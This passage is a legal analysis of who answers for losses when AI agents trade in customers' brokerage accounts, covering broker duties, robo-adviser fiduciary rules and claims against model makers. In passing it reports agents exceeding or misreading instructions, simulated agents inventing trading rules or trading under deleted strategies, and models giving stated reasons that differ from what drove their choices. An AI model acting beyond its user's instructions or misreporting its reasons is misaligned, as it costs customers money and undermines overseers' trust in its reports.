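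A broker almost certainly makes no recommendation when a connected agent picks the trades. Claude chose the expiry date for Inskip's options, and Interactive Brokers received a finished draft. NASD's earlier rule excluded brokers who merely take orders, and Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Issues Interpretive Release* (2019) confirms that Regulation Best Interest does not cover trades that the investor directs or the broker did not solicit. Anthropic's suggestion may have been a call to action, but that rule covers only brokers and the people who work for them.

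A broker could still take on duties in two ways. First, NASD warned that linking to another company's website might create duties, depending on how far the broker endorsed the content and how the two companies were related. A broker that advertised one outside model as a good stock picker would run that risk. Second, the SEC counts advice about which type of account to open as a recommendation. Telling all customers that agent accounts exist is probably too general to count, but a pop-up urging a particular customer to move their savings into one looks much more like a recommendation. The broker would then have to consider the likely cost, the alternatives and the customer's finances.

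When the broker supplies the agent, what the broker owes depends on what the customer asked for. A customer who types "buy $200 of Ford" has already chosen the stock, so there is no recommendation. If the agent buys 200 shares instead, the customer can complain about a botched order, but not under Regulation Best Interest.

But customers can ask for much more than that. Robinhood lets them set up "Loops," tasks that the agent repeats on a schedule, and Roberts quotes the company suggesting a strategy that looks for opportunities overnight. Suppose a customer sets one up with approvals on, and in the morning the agent proposes buying 20 shares of an airline that the customer has never mentioned. The agent has proposed a specific stock to one customer, based on that customer's account, and asked for approval. Under NASD's examples, this is very close to a recommendation.

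With approvals off, the customer sees no proposal, so there seems to be no communication to judge as a recommendation. FINRA closed a similar gap for human brokers by explaining, in its published answers on suitability, that brokers who trade for a customer without informing the customer have implicitly recommended those trades. The SEC interprets "recommendation" consistently with FINRA's precedents, so the same reasoning should apply to Regulation Best Interest. Robinhood could reply that, unlike the victims in the older cases, its customer agreed in advance to trades without being asked and can see each one in the account afterwards. But it would be strange if a broker could escape the duty to give good advice by consulting the customer less.

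A Loop might create duties even on days when the agent makes no trades. Brokers have no general duty to monitor customers' accounts, but if a broker agrees to review one at set times, the SEC treats each review that leads to no trade as an implicit recommendation to hold. A broker-supplied agent that checks a customer's shares every morning does much the same thing. The broker would argue that the customer set a timer on software and that the firm never agreed to review anything. Robinhood's statement that it does not monitor agents supports that argument.

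### Is hosting an agent the same as giving advice?

Robinhood's position is that it hosts agents and does not advise anyone. NASD's 2001 guidance gives this position some support. NASD accepted search tools that customers "use and direct" on their own, provided the broker did not tilt the results towards shares it wanted to sell. A Robinhood customer writes the instructions and picks the model, which can choose from a wide range of shares. NASD was also concerned about algorithms that apply subjective factors the broker had developed, but Robinhood did not train the OpenAI model that might prefer one airline to another.

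The weakness in this argument is that the broker writes the software around the model, selects the data firms and can give the model standing instructions that the customer never sees. FINRA has also found that some brokers selling shares in private companies wrongly attributed the recommendation to the company that issued the shares, according to freewritings.law's *FINRA's 2026 report flags issues and effective practices relating to private placements* (2026). Debevoise & Plimpton, an American law firm, concludes in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that the law offers no "GenAI made me do it" defence. That conclusion concerns firms that use AI to prepare their own recommendations, however, and Robinhood denies that it makes any.

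In December 2020 Massachusetts regulators accused Robinhood of breaching a state rule on brokers' duties, partly by using game-like features and lists of popular shares to encourage inexperienced customers to trade. Robinhood replied that customers made their own decisions and that it recommended nothing. The state's highest court upheld the rule in 2023, and in January 2024 Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle that case and a complaint about a data breach. The settlement left open whether an app's design can amount to a recommendation. An agent that names a share to buy comes much closer to recommending it than a list of popular shares does.

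Robinhood's marketing also weakens the comparison with asking a friend. Vlad Tenev promised "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms" when he announced the product. Executives told Roberts that the agents and their data would put customers on a similar footing to Wall Street. The test is how a reasonable customer would understand a message, so advertising an agent as professional-grade makes it harder for a broker to argue that nobody should take the agent's picks as advice.

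Robinhood's own agents ask for approval unless the customer turns that off. This default protects customers from many errors, but it also means that a typical customer receives a specific proposal with a button to accept it. A broker that adopts this safer design may therefore be more exposed to a claim that it recommended the trade.

Fees bear more on whether the firm had a conflict of interest than on whether it made a recommendation. Roberts reports that Robinhood is offering one of OpenAI's cheaper models free until the end of 2026 and charging a standard rate for the others, based on how much text the model processes. A broker that charges this way and also collects money for each order earns more when the agent processes more text and trades more often. If the agent's picks are recommendations, the broker must disclose that interest. Payment for advice could also bring the firm under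 the stricter rules for investment advisers, which the next section covers.

FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* may be the most awkward rule for brokers, though it has nothing to do with recommendations. It applies when a customer gives a broker *discretion* over an account, meaning the broker decides what to trade. The customer must give written authority to a "stated individual or individuals," and the firm must accept the account in writing. Someone at the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and the firm must review the account often enough to catch excessive trading.

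The rule makes an exception for choosing the time or price of an order for a definite amount of a particular security. The exception covers an agent told to buy $200 of Ford at a good moment today, but not one told to find a good share, which has full discretion. The exception normally lapses at the end of the business day, so an agent told to buy Ford whenever it looks cheap this month would need the customer's signed instruction.

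If the broker exercises that discretion, its product breaks the rule. A language model is not an individual, and no employee could approve orders in writing as fast as Robinhood's testing agreement allowed, up to one a minute. Brokers would answer that the customer exercises the discretion, using software as a tool, and that the rule was written to restrain salespeople, not to stop people from automating their own trades. That argument is strong for a strategy with precise conditions, such as buying Ford below $10 and selling above $12, but much weaker when the customer has typed "make me some money" and software built by the broker has decided everything else.

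A broker-supplied agent that picks a share for a particular customer probably makes a recommendation, as NASD and the SEC have described the term, but an agent that carries out a detailed strategy the customer wrote probably does not. No regulator appears to have ruled on either case.

A broker that accepted the duty would find it hard to meet. According to Debevoise, a prompt that leaves out the customer's finances and tolerance for risk would probably fail the care obligation. The firm must also be able to show why the agent chose one investment over the alternatives. The agent's own explanation may not be enough, since Barton and colleagues found that models favoured tokens named after animals but cited market data as the reason.

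### What a breach is worth to the customer

Regulation Best Interest gives customers no new right to sue, as Ropes & Gray explain, and no right to reverse the trade. The SEC and FINRA can fine a broker that breaks it, but a fine does not necessarily compensate anyone. Customers instead cite the rule in arbitration as evidence of how a careful broker behaves.

NASD told firms that a disclaimer cannot remove their duty once a message reasonably looks like a recommendation. State law may give customers more protection, because courts in many states let them sue for breach of fiduciary duty when a broker has discretion over their account. A federal court in Michigan explained in *Leib v. Merrill Lynch* (1978) that a broker who only carries out a customer's orders owes narrow duties, while one who decides the trades owes broad ones. Who exercises discretion therefore matters for compensation as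 well as for the paperwork FINRA requires.

*When AI Picks the Trades*, a post by the law firm Shustak Reynolds & Partners, predicts that arbitrators are unlikely to accept that the client bears all responsibility, even in a self-directed account. The firm represents both brokers and investors, and it sells its services to brokers worried about this liability. The post cites no decided case.

Regulators may address this question before arbitrators do. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that SEC examiners plan new reviews of how brokers follow Regulation Best Interest. Examiners usually keep their findings private, so customers may learn the SEC's view of agents only if it brings a case or publishes guidance.

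### Duties on every order

A broker that recommends nothing still has to run its business competently. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, explains that Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. A firm that lets software trade in customers' accounts would need a system that takes account of that software. One bad trade does not show that the system was poor. A customer would have a better case if the broker had ignored many similar complaints or had never tested how its agent handles ambiguous instructions.

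FINRA Rule 2090 also requires brokers to know the essential facts about every customer and about the authority of each person acting for that customer. A broker that knows an AI model is sending the orders, but not what limits the customer set for it, arguably knows less than it would about a human assistant. But the rule refers only to persons acting for customers, so the broker could argue that it needs to know only the customer.

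*Best execution* is the duty to make reasonable efforts to get the best price available for an order, including one placed by an agent. In December 2020 Robinhood paid $65 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to seek the best prices for customers' orders and had misled customers about how it earned money from those orders. The SEC calculated that customers had lost $34.1 million, even after accounting for what they saved on commissions.

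Customers can recover little under this duty for an agent's mistakes. If the agent buys 200 Ford shares instead of $200 worth, and the broker pays $10 a share when another market offered them at $9.98, the customer can complain about only $4. The duty concerns the price of an order, not whether the customer wanted it.

A broker must also check a customer's finances and experience before letting them trade options at all. Robinhood once gave much of this job to software. In June 2021 FINRA fined the company $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest, for a range of failures, including its reliance on "option account approval bots" that accepted illogical answers, such as customers under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience of trading options.

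An AI agent weakens the safeguard in a new way, because the broker approves the customer based on the customer's knowledge, but the agent chooses the options. A customer who understands bull call spreads might catch Claude's mistake about the expiry date if asked to approve the order, but nobody checks the order if the agent trades alone. The approval rule does not require brokers to test the agent's knowledge.

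### The lesson of Knight Capital

The broker's strictest duty is to check orders before they reach the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system to have automatic controls. These must block orders that exceed preset credit limits, fall outside appropriate price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. If a retail broker sends all its orders through another firm, the duty falls on the firm with direct access.

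The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, then one of the largest trading firms in America. On 1 August 2012 Knight switched on new software for handling ordinary investors' orders, but a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server started running again and kept sending orders because it did not register that customers' orders had already been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

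The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left its systems. Before the market opened, the system also sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the loss.

Knight bore the loss because the unwanted shares ended up in its own account, but when an agent or a broker's connector malfunctions, they end up in the customer's. The controls are the same, but a broker has less of its own money at stake when they fail to protect a retail customer. If Robinhood's connector repeated a $200 order 20 times, the customer could point out that the rule specifically covers duplicates. The firm might answer that agents often split a purchase into several equal orders, and that its system could not tell those orders from duplicates.

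These controls were built to protect markets and firms from ruinous orders, so they let small mistakes through. Almost any filter would pass a $2,000 order for Ford shares from a customer who wanted $200 worth. A $200,000 order from an account holding $5,000 would fail for lack of money. Many harmful errors lie between those extremes, such as spending a customer's entire balance on one company's shares. Webull's optional caps show that a broker could practically set tighter limits for each agent account, but the rule does not require a limit that matches the customer's instruction.

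After Knight's malfunction, the exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. The exchanges call such trades *clearly erroneous*. During normal hours, price bands now stop most shares from trading far from their recent average price, and the exchanges seldom review trades inside the bands.

The bands do not operate before the opening or after the close, when the exchanges instead review trades under fixed guidelines. A trade generally qualifies only if its price differs from the reference price by at least 20% for shares worth up to $25, 10% for shares worth up to $50, and 6% for more expensive shares. The broker has to request the review, usually within 30 minutes of the trade. If an agent overpays while the customer is asleep, the customer therefore depends on the broker to notice in time.

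### What FINRA has told brokers about agents

FINRA first discussed AI agents separately in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or take so many steps that nobody could trace how they reached a result. It also said that a badly designed reward, the signal used to train a model, could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to track and restrict agents' actions and where a human should step in.

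*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by senior FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, followed up on advice for firms "exploring and developing AI agents." It listed the kinds of agents that brokers had begun to explore, including "trade execution agents," which analyse markets, devise strategies and place trades. The post described member firms' own use of agents and created no new requirements. It came out months before Robinhood and Interactive Brokers let customers connect their own agents to their accounts.

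FINRA took a firmer line in its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The safeguards FINRA suggests include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents away from systems for trading, payments and account changes. In Almazora's account, the advice again concerns brokerage firms' own controls.

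A broker that followed the last suggestion literally could not offer an AI trading agent. FINRA may have been thinking of agents that help a firm's staff, for which access to trading systems is an unnecessary risk. But the firm also runs the agent it supplies to customers, and that agent has the access FINRA advises against. The suggestions are not rules, so offering such an agent is not a violation by itself. A customer could still cite the suggestions to argue that the broker knew the danger and needed other strong safeguards.

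The suggestions are harder to apply to a connected agent. The broker can log the requests that arrive through its connector, limit what the connector allows and cut the connection, but it cannot inspect the model's reasoning or test each new version. It may not even know when the AI company has replaced the model behind a customer's agent.

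## What must a firm that manages money by algorithm answer for?

A firm that has agreed to manage a customer's money can't argue, as a broker can, that the customer chose the trades, or at least chose the software that made them. If the firm's software buys 200 shares of Ford when the customer's plan called for $200 worth, the mistake is the firm's. Under the rule that a program's acts belong to whoever uses it, a customer who connects an outside agent usually bears the loss, but here the firm bears it because the firm is using the program.

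Robo-advisers have managed money by algorithm for more than a decade. They have a record, which AI trading agents still lack, of official guidance and of cases in which clients got money back over faulty software. However, that software mostly followed fixed rules, unlike a language model.

### The duty

A robo-adviser is an investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and therefore owes its clients a fiduciary duty. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) describes that duty and confirms that it applies in full to automated advisers.

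The duty of care requires the firm to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's finances, experience and goals. The SEC says, for example, that derivatives such as options may suit a retail client with conservative goals as protection against another risk in the portfolio, but may not as a bet on which way a price will move. Inskip's oil trade was such a bet, so a robo-adviser would need a good reason to make it for a client like that.

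The firm must also monitor the customer's account, and this duty is "relatively extensive" when it manages a portfolio continuously for a fee based on the account's value. Robinhood, by contrast, tells customers who connect an agent that they must monitor their own positions. If an adviser's software kept buying under a strategy the client had deleted, as one of DX Research Group's simulated agents did, the firm would have to answer for not noticing.

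Under its duty of loyalty, the firm must not put its own interests ahead of the client's. It must remove each conflict of interest or disclose it clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. Even if the client consents, the firm's advice must still be in the client's best interest.

A firm breaches neither duty when a sensible portfolio falls with the market. But the SEC can win a case under section 206(2) of the Act by showing ordinary carelessness, without proving that anyone meant to mislead.

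The firm's best defence is often the agreed scope of its service. A client cannot waive the fiduciary duty, but can agree with the firm on what it will do, including how often it will check the account, provided the firm explains this fully. A firm that offers an AI agent could promise only to carry out a strategy the client has written. It would still owe care and loyalty, but the client would have a weaker complaint if the strategy was foolish.

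### Could a broker's agent make the broker an adviser?

Robinhood treats Robinhood Strategies as advice and Robinhood Agents as something else, although both can choose investments without asking the customer each time.

The Advisers Act exempts brokers only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. The SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account fails the first condition. For a trading agent, that condition depends on whether the broker or the customer exercises the discretion, as does FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts.

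Special compensation generally means payment other than a commission. Robinhood's charge for the more expensive models might count if a regulator saw it as payment for advice, though Robinhood could argue that it is payment for computing. A broker that failed either condition would owe the duties of an adviser and might have been operating without the right registration. No regulator appears to have taken this view of a trading agent.

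### What the SEC's staff expected

In February 2017 the staff of the SEC's investment management division published guidance for robo-advisers, reprinted in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents on digital advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis. The guidance covers disclosure, information about the client, and the firm's compliance programme. It gives the staff's views and is not a rule, but a firm that ignored it would have trouble showing that it had been careful.

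The staff suggested that firms tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, and explain what it assumes and where it may fail, for instance that it might rebalance a portfolio regardless of market conditions. They also suggested that firms explain how far humans oversee the accounts, when they would override the algorithm, and whether another company built it. Because many clients never speak to a person, the staff wanted the important warnings to appear before sign-up and not in a footnote.

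The staff worried that many firms relied on short online questionnaires to learn about their clients. Some asked only about age, income and goals, and gave the client no way to add context. The staff suggested that the software flag conflicting answers, such as a request for a conservative strategy invested mainly in high-yield bonds, which are risky. Some firms also let clients override the recommended portfolio by moving a slider. The staff thought the firm should then explain why its recommendation might suit the client better.

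The third part builds on an SEC rule that requires every registered adviser to adopt written compliance procedures and review them each year. For a robo-adviser, SEC staff suggested procedures for testing the code before and after release, telling clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios, and overseeing any outside company that develops or manages the code.

SEC examiners later checked how well firms were doing and published their findings in November 2021. Nearly all the robo-advisers they examined received a deficiency letter, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). Such a letter lists problems for the firm to fix and is not a fine. CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers* reports that many firms had no procedures for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended. SEC staff had suggested such procedures more than four years earlier,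 and the algorithms were far simpler than a language model.

### What clients have recovered

The table shows the SEC's main settlements over automated money management. In each one the firm settled without a trial.

| Firm | What went wrong | What the firm paid |
|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Concealed a coding error that had disabled much of its control of risk | $216.8 million to clients and a $25 million penalty |
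| Wealthfront, 2018 | Told clients it watched for trades that would spoil a tax benefit, but did not | $250,000 penalty |
| Schwab, 2022 | Did not disclose that the cash it held in portfolios would probably reduce returns | $187 million, for clients |
| Betterment, 2023 | Misdescribed its tax service and failed to disclose coding errors in it | $9 million penalty, for clients |

AXA Rosenberg is the closest precedent for a trading agent that goes wrong, because a fault in its software lost clients money. The firm managed money for institutions such as pension funds, using a model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes how one part of the model measured risks and another, the optimizer, weighed them against expected returns. Some risk figures reached the optimizer as decimals and others as percentages,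 and the two programmers who linked the parts in 2007 left out the code needed to convert them. The optimizer would then treat a 5% risk, written as 0.05, as a hundred times smaller than it was. Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and simulations run before the release did not reveal the error.

An employee found the error in June 2009 and proposed fixing it immediately. A senior official, whom the SEC later identified as co-founder Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet and leave it in place. Clients were already complaining that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, and the firm blamed volatile markets. The firm finished correcting the code in November 2009 but told clients only in April 2010, after SEC examiners had announced a visit.

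The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios. Cornerstone Research, an outside firm, calculated the loss by estimating how each portfolio would have performed without the error. Clients therefore bore the ordinary losses of the 2008 financial crisis, and AXA Rosenberg paid only for the additional loss the error caused. The payment covered every month the error affected an account, including the two years before anyone at the firm knew of it.

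SEC (2012) said the cases against the firm and Rosenberg were the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model, and that clients had recovered all their losses. Rosenberg separately paid a $2.5 million penalty and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry (Stempel, 2011). Clients withdrew money, and by June 2011 the firm managed $29 billion, down from about $70 billion at the end of 2009.

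The SEC's main complaint against AXA Rosenberg was that it breached its fiduciary duty by hiding the error and delaying the repair. A firm whose AI agent made an honest mistake would point to that difference. But the SEC also found a separate violation in the weak testing that let the error run undetected for more than two years. A firm that released an agent without serious testing could therefore be at fault even if it disclosed the first bad trade the same day. It is less certain that the firm would also have to repay every client, since AXA Rosenberg agreed to its payment in a settlement and admitted no wrongdoing.

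The Wealthfront case shows how little a client may get when the harm is small. Wealthfront offered *tax-loss harvesting*, selling investments that have fallen so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains. Buying the same investment back within 30 days is a *wash sale*, which usually delays the tax benefit. Wealthfront had said it would monitor for wash sales. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Wealthfront failed to do so for more than three years, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the service.

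Financial Advisor reported Wealthfront's estimate that the average client harvested losses worth 5.67% of the account each year instead of 5.8%. On a $10,000 account, that is $13 less in losses to claim, or about $3 in tax for someone who pays 25%. The settlement included a $250,000 penalty for the false statements but no compensation for clients.

Betterment's clients did better, receiving more than twice their estimated loss. Without telling clients, the company had begun checking some accounts less often for investment losses that could lower their taxes, and two coding errors stopped the service from working for other clients. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went to the affected clients.

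The Schwab case was about loyalty. Schwab's automated portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash from 2015 to 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab's affiliated bank lent out that cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC faulted Schwab for not disclosing its finding that holding the cash would make clients less money under most market conditions (*Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees*, 2022).

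The software worked as Schwab intended, so no client could have found the problem by looking for mistakes. Customers would have the same difficulty with a broker whose agent had standing instructions to trade often. Schwab had to explain its financial interest because it was an adviser, and the SEC used the firm's internal analysis as proof. A broker that denied making recommendations would also deny having to explain its agent's incentives.

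### What clients can win for themselves

Most of this money reached clients because the SEC brought a case. Clients who sue on their own cannot use the Advisers Act to recover their losses. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Act lets a client ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and return the fees, minus the value of any service received, but not claim damages. The Court specifically excluded compensation for a fall in the value of the investments.

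That remedy is worth almost nothing to a small investor. The average Robinhood Strategies customer had roughly $5,600 invested in April. If the firm charged 0.25% a year, a customer who cancelled the contract would get back at most $14 for each year.

Clients therefore sue under state law, for breach of fiduciary duty or negligence. They have to show what the firm did wrong and that it caused the loss, but they are in a stronger position than a brokerage customer because the firm cannot deny that it agreed to look after their money. AXA Rosenberg's clients brought these claims, and some pension funds added claims under the federal law on workplace benefits. The firm asked the court to dismiss the case, but the two sides settled after mediation for $65 million, which the clients received in addition to the $216.8 million, according to *In re AXA Rosenberg Investor Litigation* by BLB&G, one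 of the clients' law firms.

Retail clients would find that result hard to repeat. The average AXA Rosenberg portfolio lost more than $350,000 to the error, enough for a lawyer to take an interest in the case, and the SEC had already investigated the firm and published its findings. A Betterment client who lost $160 could realistically recover it only through a regulator or a suit on behalf of many clients.

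Advisers have much less freedom than brokers to limit their liability by contract. Section 215(a) of the Advisers Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act. The SEC goes further on *hedge clauses*, terms that try to limit an adviser's liability. It sees few, if any, lawful ways for an adviser to use one to exclude a retail client's claims that cannot be waived under state or federal law. Such a clause may mislead clients into thinking they have no claim, even if the contract says elsewhere that they keep these rights.

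That view would cause problems for the catch-all phrase in Public's and Robinhood's terms, which limits liability as far as the law permits. The SEC could treat such wording in an adviser's contract with a retail client as a violation in itself. In 2022 it fined an advisory firm, Comprehensive Capital Management, $50,000 over a hedge clause in its contracts with mostly retail clients. An adviser would find it especially hard to defend Public's exclusion of all losses from a misread instruction.

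### Promises about what the software can do

A client may also claim that the firm exaggerated its software's abilities. The best-known dispute of this kind is *Tyndaris v VWM*, which reached the English courts in 2019. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, had agreed to let the investment firm Tyndaris manage $2.5 billion, most of it borrowed, using an AI system called K1. K1 scanned news and social media to gauge investors' mood, predicted the direction of US stock futures, and sent orders to a broker.

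K1 started trading in late 2017 and was soon losing money, including more than $20 million on 14 February 2018. Li's investment company, VWM, stopped trading with it. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, arguing that Tyndaris had overstated what K1 could do. VWM said the February loss was caused by a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when a price falls to a set level, and that a system as sophisticated as Tyndaris described would not have placed it. Tyndaris replied that it had never guaranteed a profit. The parties settled before trial, so no judge decided whether K1 had fallen short of what Tyndaris promised.

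Under VWM's approach, the client needs to show only that a specific statement about the AI system was false and that the client relied on it. This has an advantage over claiming that the system traded badly, because the client does not need to explain why it made a trade. The statement must be one that can be false, such as a claim that the system had passed certain tests. A hope that the system will beat the market usually does not qualify, and Robinhood's phrase "tools once reserved for hedge funds" is closer to that.

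The SEC can punish such statements even if no client has lost money. In March 2024 two small advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely said that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments.

### How well the old guidance fits a language model

If a registered robo-adviser replaced its algorithm with an agent that ran on a language model, its duty would not change, and much of the 2017 guidance would still apply. Before the sign-up screen, the firm could still tell clients which company's model it used and how closely people watched the accounts. The staff's advice on clients who override a recommended portfolio would matter more, because these clients could type any strategy they liked. If a strategy contradicted the client's other settings, the agent could ask about the conflict before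 trading.

The suggestion that firms describe the algorithm's function and limits is harder to follow. A conventional robo-adviser can say that clients with a given score receive a given mix of funds. A firm that used a language model could describe the data and instructions it supplied, but could not reliably explain why the model preferred one airline to another. If the firm passed on the model's explanation, the statement might be false, since a model's stated reasons can differ from what drove its choice.

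Testing also changes when the algorithm is a language model. A careful check would have caught AXA Rosenberg's error every time, but a language model's answers vary, so the firm has to run it through each situation many times and measure how often it makes mistakes. An agent that sent one wrong order in every thousand might seem reliable, but if it placed one order a month for each of 100,000 clients, it would send about 100 wrong orders a month. Since the firm would know to expect these mistakes, it would be hard to call the firm careful unless it had a way to find them and repay the clients.

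The staff also suggested *backtesting*, which means running the code on past market data. A language model's training data may have included which shares rose in those markets, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed formula. A firm could test the model on events after its training ended, but that leaves a shorter history, which may not include a crash.

A change of code also no longer means what it did in 2017. AXA Rosenberg's managers could list every change to their model. A firm that rents a model may find that the provider has replaced it, or the firm may change the agent's behaviour by rewording a few instructions. Such rewording removed most of the invented trading rules in DX Research Group's tests, and a careless edit could presumably introduce them. Model providers usually let business customers keep using a dated version for some time. A robo-adviser could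 stay on one version until it had tested the next, and treat each new version or edit as a change that clients might need to hear about.

The guidance on questionnaires fits AI agents worst, though not always to the firm's disadvantage. An agent can ask follow-up questions, which the staff noticed many forms could not do. But a conversation has no fixed end, so a client can reveal new facts at any time, such as mentioning that they have just retired while asking about a tax document. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, knowing that a client has retired could oblige an adviser to ask again about the client's circumstances. A firm whose software had read that message would struggle to claim it didn't know about the retirement. The staff also warned firms not to imply that they consider information they ignore, and an agent that chats as if it remembers everything may give that impression.

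A cautious firm could avoid most of these problems by using the language model only to talk to clients and a fixed algorithm to choose investments. The guidance would then apply almost as written, although the model could still misunderstand what a client wanted. Clients would, however, lose the freedom that makes a trading agent attractive, such as being able to ask for something like Inskip's oil trade.

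Hiring an outside model provider would not by itself relieve the firm of its duty to the client, whichever design the firm chose. AXA Rosenberg's model came from a sister company, and the SEC made the parent company, the sister company and the manager each liable for the full payment. A robo-adviser that rented its model would probably have to compensate the client for its own carelessness in choosing, testing or supervising the model, and then try to recover the money from the provider. Unlike a customer with a connected agent, the client can start by suing one firm that agreed to look after the money.

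## Can the customer recover from the maker of the model or the tools?

If the broker owes nothing, a customer with a connected agent can seek recovery only from the model provider and any tool provider. The customer will probably recover little from either, because American negligence law mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and a bad trade causes only financial loss. The most promising claims are about false statements the company itself made about its product.

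### The contract and its cap

A contract claim needs a broken promise, and model providers promise little about how well their models work. In late 2025 their terms also capped what an ordinary subscriber could recover at a few hundred dollars.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that such caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which drew on reporting by Reuters. Anthropic acknowledged that an agent could carry out financial transactions that are difficult to reverse. It also listed questions the law has not settled, including whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they bind the person who deployed the agent.

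Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over an omission. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing that Anthropic made public on 26 October. The passage on caps is therefore not an admission that Anthropic expects to lose. A customer could still use the filing to show that Anthropic foresaw harmful transactions, which would help with a negligence claim.

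### Carelessness that costs only money

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care and caused the loss by breaching it. Claims over bad trades usually fail because of the *economic loss rule*, under which a company generally has no duty to avoid carelessly costing someone money unless it also injures them or damages their property. If Claude buys 180 unwanted Ford shares and each falls by 50 cents, the customer loses $90 but suffers no injury or property damage, so the rule would generally bar a negligence claim.

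Courts worry that financial harm can spread to an unlimited number of people, and they reason that people who have a contract can agree in advance who bears the loss. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner accused a bank of carelessly handling requests to modify two loans. The California Supreme Court held that the economic loss rule barred the negligence claim because it arose from the loan contracts. A customer who subscribes to Claude also has a contract, so a negligence claim against its maker would probably fail for the same reason.

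A customer whose broker supplies the agent may have no contract with the model provider, which leaves more room to argue for recovery. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary prepared a will but failed to have it properly witnessed, so the intended heir received an eighth of the estate instead of all of it. The California Supreme Court allowed the heir's claim even though she had never hired the notary, partly because the whole purpose of the work was to benefit her. A customer could say that the broker rented the model to trade for people like them. The provider would reply that it supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses and knows nothing about any one broker's customers.

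If a court did find a duty, it would have to decide how careful a model provider must be. No company can yet make a language model that never misreads an instruction, so one mistake is weak evidence of carelessness. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users about errors and Walters had not shown that it took less care than a reasonable company would. A trading customer would have a stronger case with evidence of an easy fix that the company knew about and didn't make, such as the rewording that removed most of the invented rules in DX Research Group's tests.

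A larger case may clarify the standard. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. However, a state enforcing the law is in a very different position from a customer trying to recover $90.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes judging everyone involved by what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of intent. The maker would be liable for careless design and training. A company that hosts a model for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use, and users would have to check its output as long as errors are common. Warning people about a flaw would not excuse a careless design.

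Under this proposal, the Ford customer could ask why Anthropic had not trained Claude to query an order for ten times the amount typed, and Anthropic could ask why the customer had turned approvals off. But the proposal does not overcome the economic loss rule. Ayres and Balkin take the ordinary duty of care from a restatement of tort law that ties it to "a risk of physical harm". The two areas they discuss, defamation and copyright, already allow claims without physical harm.

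### Could the model provider be the customer's agent?

A human agent who carelessly loses the principal's money can owe compensation even though the loss is purely financial. A customer could therefore try to show that the model provider was their agent. In a claim involving Claude, the legal agent would be Anthropic, not the model.

The closest support comes from *Mobley v. Workday*, a dispute over AI screening of job applicants. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them, often hearing back within minutes. He sued Workday instead of the employers, under discrimination laws that cover "any agent" of an employer, and Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed. According to Mobley, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting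 others, not just mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

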